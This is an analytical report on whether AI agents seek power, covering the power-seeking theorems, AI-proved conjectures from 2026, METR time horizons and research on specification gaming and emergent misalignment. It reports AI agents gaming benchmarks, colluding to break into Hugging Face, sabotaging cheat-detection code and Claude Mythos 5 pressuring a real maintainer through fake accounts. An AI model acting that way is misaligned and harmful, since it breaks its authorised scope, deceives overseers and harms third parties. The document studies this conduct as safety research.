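The theorems assume an agent that sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't see the whole state in most real tasks and that "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal". KataGo, for example, is superhuman at Go but loses to the cyclic attack. The results also depend on how much the agent values future rewards, since an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 maximizes only the next one. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment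 where most goals can be reached more directly without gaining power. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Later work relaxes the assumption that the agent acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that someone could redirect them towards different goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose work Clark summarises, argue that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

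### The options a chess engine keeps open

For a chess engine, the states are board positions, and we can treat the opponent as part of the environment. Captured pieces don't return (a pawn can become a new queen, but that uses up the pawn), so a player with more pieces can usually reach a wider range of positions. So can a player whose pieces have more legal moves. If we knew the rules but not the engine's goal, the argument would therefore predict that the engine tends to seek material and mobility, and that it avoids being checkmated, because that ends the game.

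Strong players do care about all of these. But the argument would also predict that an engine will usually avoid checkmating its opponent, since that ends the game too. Engines deliver checkmate as soon as they can, because their programmers gave them that goal. The amateur who had an extra queen against Stockfish also exchanged pieces at every opportunity, which was the right way to win even though it left the amateur with fewer options. Once we know an agent's goal, we learn much less about what it will do by counting its options.

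The argument implies nothing about whether a chess engine would resist shutdown. An optimal Pac-Man player avoids the ghosts because "game over" is a state of the game, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the player to stop someone from unplugging the console. Similarly, shutdown isn't among the N outcomes a chess engine compares, however strong the engine is.

An outcome adds to N only if the agent's model of the world includes it, the agent's goal ranks it differently from other outcomes, and the agent's actions could help bring it about. Shutdown would therefore count only for a program more like the Go player that designers widened step by step. Such a program could represent a coming shutdown, aim for the most total wins over a year, and send messages or run commands.

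A wider model of the world wouldn't give a program a reason to seek lasting power if its goal stayed narrow. A program could model power switches and be able to send messages, but have no goal beyond winning its current game. During the game, it would have a reason to delay shutdown, and perhaps to borrow another computer if that made winning more likely. It would have no reason to prevent shutdown afterwards, because its goal ranks all outcomes after the game equally.

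Predicting that the program would seek power over people requires further assumptions. People would have to control something relevant to its goals, and it would have to rate overpowering them above alternatives such as trading with them, persuading them or just doing its job. A program with the goal of playing as many games as possible could get many of them by being enjoyable to play against.

### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

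The theorems describe most of the goals an agent could have, but developers do not pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues mention in a footnote that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others. Thorstad thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorems to predict behaviour.

Thorstad imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three-quarters of the ways to arrange the values across the four outcomes rank a crime highest. But listing more crimes doesn't make Thorstad more dangerous, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

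Another of his examples replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning that made most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown will make most of them favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, if we take this prediction seriously. If we reject it because an agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place.

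A defender of the theorems could reply that real agents will have goals about things in the world, such as finishing a project, and that shutdown and Dreamland would both prevent them from achieving those goals. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about which goals training produces, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to hold without one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on training. Suppose that training gives an agent the intended goal, which includes accepting shutdown, with probability q, and that otherwise the agent's goal is as good as random. The probability that it would rather avoid shutdown is then

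(1 − q) × N / (N + 1)

With N = 99, this is about 50% if q is 50%, and about 1% if q is 99%. Raising N from 99 to a million makes almost no difference to either number. So once an agent has a fair number of options, the important disagreement is about how reliably developers can instil the goals they intend.

Thorstad accepts that they will sometimes fail, but argues that most failures would be mild. For example, an agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. An agent would want a takeover only if it cared far too little about people losing control, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed everything people would lose.

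The known failures he discusses come mostly from simple systems. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the literal task in a way its designers did not intend. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

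Thorstad argues that language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

That test provides only weak support. A model may answer a question well and still act badly in the middle of a long task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on language models, which could presumably have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong. Answers are also easy to change. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) found that one model endorsed strategies such as avoiding shutdown in 82% of its answers with one added instruction and in 3% with an opposing one. Thorstad is right that a few bad goals in simple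 systems don't establish a tendency towards takeover, but his examples mostly concern whether models understand what people want, which is different from whether they want it too.

### How strong the bias is

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks what a perfectly rational agent would then be likely to do. In a single choice between two acts, random desires favour each act equally often, so we can't predict which the agent will choose. When there are more than two acts, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, it often tends to keep its present desires, and it tends to choose acts that give it more choices later.

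The bias towards more choices is the same effect as in the example with N outcomes. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If 99 prizes are still to come, the agent should take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the others, which has a probability of 1%.

An agent that keeps its choices open may still risk death. For example, suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the later choices are available only if it plays, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would leave an agent with more choices, since dealing with other agents creates many of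 them.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either. Similarly, the biases could make an attack on humanity more likely than another random project without making it at all likely.

These results depend partly on how Gallow sets up the choices. Agents in this model can care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might refuse to conquer anyone because that would interrupt its calculations. Allowing such preferences is reasonable for real agents, but it also makes almost any behaviour rational for some set of desires, so the model yields few general predictions, as one would expect.

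Clark tries to avoid the problem by making no assumption about how likely different goals are. An agent with any goal that takes time will achieve less of it if stopped early, so the agent has some reason to make people less likely to stop it. It might attack them, but it might also obey them, make itself indispensable or influence the few people in charge of the off switch.

Clark's argument applies to agents that are sure of both their goal and their competence, and so see nothing to gain from being corrected. An agent unsure of what it should be doing might prefer to leave people in control. Clark also concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The same seems true of Omohundro's chess robot. If it wants to play chess tomorrow, it has a reason to stay on, but that reason could be too weak to outweigh anything else it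 cares about.

### When power fails to rank the options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats the thesis more generally and more favourably, responding to both Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney considers an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and defines its power at any point as the range of probabilities it could give the different outcomes through its choice of strategy.

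Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the coherence arguments for expecting this of any capable agent. He assumes very little about its goals: no outcome is favoured in advance, and no set of values is ruled out except indifference to everything.

He then proves that power is a convergent goal in several senses. If one position offers every outcome another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If its range of outcomes extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. A weaker version holds even when the two positions lead to different outcomes, as long as a relabelled copy of the smaller range fits strictly inside the larger one.

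Survival and information are good examples of widely useful means. An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, so survival rarely reduces the outcomes it can reach. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can always ignore it. These results strongly support the claim that some means are widely useful, and they support part of the claim that agents will pursue those means.

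Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, however. Tarsney has a neat example, which is easiest to follow with four outcomes. The agent can have a veto, which lets it rule out one outcome while chance picks evenly among the other three. Or it can have a boost, which gives one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. Which is better depends on what the agent wants:

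| Agent | Values of the four outcomes | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto because it mainly needs to avoid one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the boost because it needs one particular outcome. No single ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. To predict them, we need to know something about the kinds of goals that training produces.

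The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Most agents would want it unless seeking it had very serious downsides or they already had good prospects without it.

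The random values from the earlier example illustrate how much those prospects matter. With values between 0 and 1, the best of N outcomes is worth N/(N + 1) on average. An agent that can already choose among nine outcomes can therefore expect 0.9, while one that could choose among 99 could expect 0.99. If a failed attempt to gain the extra options would leave the agent with an outcome worth 0, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below about 9%. For the same attempt, an agent that faced a single outcome worth 0.5 would accept up to about a 49% chance of failure.

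Tarsney contrasts an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power with one that lives among many powerful rivals, as people do now. For the second agent, seeking power would be risky and could mean losing other things it values, such as a quiet life. Knowing that power is useful would then be of little help in predicting what that agent would do.

An agent can have great power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way, which is what people worried about takeover expect of a misaligned AI system. Whether they are right depends on the system's goals, and Tarsney does not try to settle that question.

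### Why capability matters only for some systems

Capability therefore matters to predictions about agents in at least two ways. A more capable agent may have a better chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is when Tarsney's results are most informative. It is also more likely to notice that a means would be useful, as Bostrom points out. But both effects require the agent to have goals that power over people could serve. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so his proof can't be evidence that a particular system does so.

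Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent with goals in the wider world would seek power over people with a probability of 5% if it had little chance of success and 60% if it had a good chance:

| System | Probability that it has such goals | Would seek power, with little chance of success | Would seek power, with a good chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-only engine | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
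| System we know little about | 20% | 1% | 12% |
| Agent known to have such goals | 100% | 5% | 60% |

A better chance of success makes power-seeking 12 times as likely for the last two systems but makes no difference for the Go engine. Knowing how capable an agent is can be very important, but it doesn't tell us whether a given system is an agent. Evidence of agency has to come from elsewhere, such as whether a system sticks to a goal through a long, unpredictable task.

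## Superhuman results from general-purpose models

Someone who knows from a machine's design that it can only play Go can ignore its strength at the game when judging whether it is dangerous. The same isn't true of the systems that proved several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, because they run on language models that also write software and operate computers, and can work for days with little help.

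A general-purpose model, unlike AlphaZero, uses one trained network for mathematics and everything else, so a proof it produces is evidence about the same system that a company might put in charge of its servers. We can't dismiss that evidence by describing the model's inputs and outputs, as we could with AlphaZero, because the inputs can be any text and, with a suitable harness, the outputs can be commands on a computer.

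Other evidence can still make a superhuman result much less informative. If evaluators have already measured how well a model breaks into computer networks, its proof of a theorem should barely change their estimate of its hacking ability. The proof is more informative about abilities that nobody has measured, or for which existing tests are too easy.

### Three theorems and the systems that proved them

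The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. Those points determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

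Claude is a general-purpose assistant, but it did not work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the work, beginning with an easier version of the problem and then moving to an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. The superhuman result therefore came from an expert and a model together, and it doesn't show how far either would have got alone. An unaided person may also have been able to solve the problem. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

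The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October, and a Lean version of the proof followed a day later. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

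Twelve days before that proof, OpenAI released 706 other results from an internal model. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. Many, but not all, of the proofs came with formal versions.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from the theory of quantum computing, implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November with a research system that runs an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Human experts have since gone through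 the proof and understood it.

This last case is the best evidence of sustained work, because the system was still making progress after two days. But people chose the problem and had built the harness for research. Claude is the most clearly general of the systems involved. Outsiders can't test the unreleased model behind the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, so they have to take its breadth partly on trust.

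### Which hypothesis the theorems support

The theorems are stronger evidence for hypothesis (a), that this particular system is dangerous, than a win at Go would be, but they are still weak evidence. A dangerous agent needs high capability, and these systems have it in at least one difficult field. But the proofs are not evidence about whether a model has aims of its own or would resist correction, because a harmless model with the same mathematical ability would have produced the same 17 million lines.

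Some people had nevertheless singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a danger sign. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI system that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the theorem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%.

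Claude proved the theorem without doing anything like what the system in Bostrom's story does. This is only slight evidence against the story, because Bostrom's system had the means to take the solar system apart and Claude does not. Yudkowsky's separate canary argument works only if a machine without dangerous abilities would have been very unlikely to prove the theorem. Hofstadter once made the same sort of assumption about chess, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger in two respects, since people named the warning sign years in advance and the machine that proved the theorem is general. But Williams points out that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

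The theorems are stronger evidence for (b), that the method will yield general agents. Predicting text and then practising on problems with checkable answers has now produced results beyond what people had achieved in several parts of mathematics. That makes it harder to argue that the method can only rearrange what people have already written. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is still unclear whether Alpöge's proof contains either.

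Mathematics does share the exact rules and unlimited practice that made Go so suitable for self-play. With AlphaZero, it was unclear whether the method could produce a broad system at all. The new results come from a system that was already broad, but it is still unclear whether such a system can become as strong as it is in mathematics in areas where nothing checks its answers.

Hypothesis (c), that dangerous agents are nearer than people had thought, depends on the results having surprised people, and they surprised many. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, would be solved by the end of the year.

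Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance to the claim that "AI is advancing much faster than most people think". Suppose they also gave another Millennium problem a 25% chance of being solved if the claim was true and a 3.6% chance if it was false, which averages out to the superforecasters' 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 7, so if the problem was solved, the forecaster should raise the 30% to 75%.

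That conclusion is about the pace of AI in mathematics. How much it should change a forecast of dangerous agents depends on how closely progress in mathematics is correlated with progress in dangerous abilities. If the two advance at the same pace, the forecast should move earlier by a similar amount, but if they are nearly independent, it should hardly change.

### Strong at some research tasks and weak at others

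Even within a single company, success at one kind of task is only loosely connected to success at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers without human help. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

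Researchers at Google DeepMind call this profile jagged. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) describes leading models as performing at expert level on many challenging tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. The Riemann proof is an example. Alpöge also tried to produce a human-readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

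One explanation for the unevenness is that models do best where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

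METR has found a similar gap. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this work too, although the gap can still grow if they improve faster at other tasks. METR rates evaluation designs from recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

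Checkability seems to explain much of the unevenness in these models, but not all of it, and OpenAI's own figures don't fit the explanation neatly. Engineers can test serving code, while monitoring a training run takes some judgment about what counts as a problem, yet the agents did far better at monitoring. The tasks probably also differed in length and difficulty, and the researchers chose which ones to hand over.

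The chasm gives a reason to doubt that current models could run a campaign for power over several years, since such a campaign offers few clear signals of success along the way. It is less reassuring about tasks whose success is easy to check. An intruder knows at once whether a stolen password works, and a thief can read a bank balance. Some of the abilities that Carlsmith lists as ways to gain power, especially hacking, can be checked like this.

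Uneven agents can also speed up AI research if people supply what the agents lack. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released only a couple of months later. The Rundown AI reports that METR found models at Anthropic were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and the evidence covers only clearly defined tasks, which models are best at.

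### How long a task a model can finish

Proving a theorem or scoring well on an exam shows that a model can reach a correct answer. METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring agency, because it tracks the length of tasks a model can complete on its own.

METR first records, or in some cases estimates, how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed less often as the human time increases, and METR fits a curve to the decline. One can write it as

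odds of success = (H / t)^k

where t is the time a skilled person needs and k sets how steeply success declines. H is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. With a horizon of 27 hours and k = 1, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, 50% of those that take 27 hours and 33% of those that take 54. The hours are always a person's. They don't measure how long the model runs, which people often get wrong.

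The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by about ten in a year. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

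A long horizon is better evidence of goal-directedness, in Soares's sense, than a high exam score, because something usually goes wrong during a 27-hour job, such as a program crashing or an early assumption proving false. But someone else set the agent's target, and METR's tasks have few of the obstacles that other people create. Nobody is competing with the agent or trying to stop it, so even a very long horizon would not show that it could win a conflict.

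The exact numbers are less reliable than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) described a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks at that time, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The newer tasks were meant to help with this shortage. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

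A bigger problem is how well the horizon carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with a clear statement of what counts as success. OpenAI's figures come from work that its researchers actually wanted done:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

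Treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting a METR-style curve to the October figures gives a horizon of a little under two and a half hours, less than a tenth of 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, using horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores, and finds a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google.

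Part of that gap comes from measuring different things. Real tasks depend on knowledge of a company's code and habits that an outsider, human or machine, would lack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better models. The comparison is still a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "any job that takes a person three or four days", though the success rate on real tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

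### Whether training for checkable answers changes conduct elsewhere

Training a general model in one domain could also affect how it behaves in others. A Go program's bad habits could affect only its play, but a bad habit that a general model picks up while learning mathematics might also appear when it answers customers' emails.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this for specification gaming. They built eight settings with an opportunity to cheat, three involving code and five not. Some examples:

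- In a programming task, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by giving that wrong answer.
- A model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The checking program accepts any text in the right format, so the model can invent a summary.
- A sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording sales that don't count.
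- A customer service agent has to give every customer a link for rating its work, and can improve its ratings by leaving out the link when a customer is angry.

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was a version of the first that had received further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. In every pair, the second model cheated more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would take a model from cheating in 10% of trials to 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning.

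The effect was much stronger in settings close to the training material. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. It rose in seven of the eight settings, so it seems to spread beyond code.

This may not be a change in character. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the rise reflects greater ability. Some of the later models had also had reinforcement learning on tasks beyond mathematics and code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned to cheat because cheating was sometimes rewarded during training, or because training taught them a style of reasoning that finds loopholes. If the first explanation is right, training on proofs in Lean should do less harm than training on ordinary programming tests, since a proof checker is much harder to exploit than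 a few flawed tests.

The study mainly measures a tendency to exploit tasks, which is very different from a desire for power. The sales agent that records a false sale meets its quota and has no evident use for anything more. In the setting closest to self-preservation, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one of them recommends a better email assistant. The researchers measured how much more often a model hid that message than a similar one recommending a better assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service. But a model might hide the message because it expects a better rating from a user who never hears of a rival, even if it has no aim of staying in use.

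When the researchers told models not to use the particular exploit, cheating fell for every model except one that had rarely cheated to begin with, and it nearly disappeared in the sales setting. This suggests that many of the models were filling a gap in their instructions rather than firmly aiming for a high score. The same kind of instruction helped less in the programming settings, and in real use nobody would know every exploit to forbid.

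### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training that rewards or demonstrates bad conduct can have much stranger effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming exercises in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. Nothing in the exercises concerned ethics or AI. When they then asked the model unrelated questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers.

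The insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. A model trained on a second version of the data, in which users explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class, did not become misaligned. The natural explanation is that the first model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user, and then behaved like that assistant in other situations. The researchers could also make the effect appear only when a trigger phrase was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

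Developers don't intentionally train their products on sabotaged code, so the result matters to them only if more ordinary training can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of an assistant gaming harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to score well under a crude rule. After this training, GPT-4.1 expressed a wish to rule over people and tried to avoid being shut down, in conversations unrelated to those tasks.

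MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to real practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other tests. When they asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of trials.

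These findings connect training with power-seeking more directly than the eight settings do, but the connection depends on what training rewarded, not on how skilled the model became. A model trained with sound checks and a model often rewarded for cheating could prove the same theorem, and we could not tell them apart by that result. The effect also depends on details that developers can change. In MacDiarmid's experiments, when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal.

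## What the conduct of AI agents shows that scores do not

A benchmark can give the same score to an agent that does its task and an agent that cheats. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Within hours, some agents worked out the data without breaking into anything. OpenAI's version of the benchmark checked only the data, so METR believes these agents could have submitted it and received perfect scores. Many kept looking for something better because they wrongly believed a scorer would also read the record of their actions. Their attempts to get around this imaginary check led to the attack on Hugging Face.

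A table of results would have shown only that the agents were good at hacking tasks. The problem extends beyond one company's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the same month that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which reached private records and private code. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

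Many of the agents that METR studied had impossible tasks. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs have no weakness that an agent could use in the required way, so an honest agent would have had to give up. These agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and they organised the search among themselves. One agent that had found its task impossible started the main message board, then gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. To get results that might help the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. The agents also got in one another's way, raised false alarms and made confident predictions that failed.

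Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours took part. They often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. At least one agent refused to join, but ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did.

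METR used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the most common:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
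| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main reason seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, and for about 30%, finding solutions or other agents' records.

### Specification gaming or power-seeking?

The agents' aim was a textbook case of specification gaming, because they wanted a passing score without doing what the benchmark's designers intended. Their methods look more like instrumental convergence. They collected credentials, computing resources and information, often without a clear idea of how these would help. The two descriptions are compatible because an agent's aim is separate from its methods.

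We would most like to know whether the agents would have kept seeking access once it stopped helping their scores. An agent that cared only about its score would lose interest, unlike one with larger ambitions. There is some evidence that the agents cared only about their scores. The newcomer that had organised so much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the benchmark, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its run ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

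Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down, so nobody saw what they would have done with their access after submitting their answers. Some of the remaining agents obtained administrator credentials for an internal OpenAI system, and METR does not know how they used them. The investigation did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

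Some of these agents readily gave up survival, the best-known instrumental goal that agents are expected to pursue. One had a very large budget left when others urged it, as an experiment, to end its run. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with instrumental convergence, because survival is useful to an agent only if surviving can still help it achieve its aim. An agent's willingness to be shut down may therefore be less reassuring when hundreds of others are working towards the same end.

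The incident strongly supports the second of the three claims that Thorstad distinguishes, that agents will pursue widely useful means. It offers almost no support for the third, that they will do so until people permanently lose control. The fairest description seems to be specification gaming on a large scale, with some power-seeking as a means. Calling it a failed takeover would be misleading, and "cheating on a test" leaves out the agents' break-in at a company.

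### Claude Mythos 5 and the people it took for characters

Later in July, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

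In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The model's reasoning described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had also concluded that GitHub, where it found them, was "genuinely real". The model may have attacked because it mistakenly thought nobody real would be affected.

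Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run from just before the model submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it whether the attack was in scope and would harm anyone.

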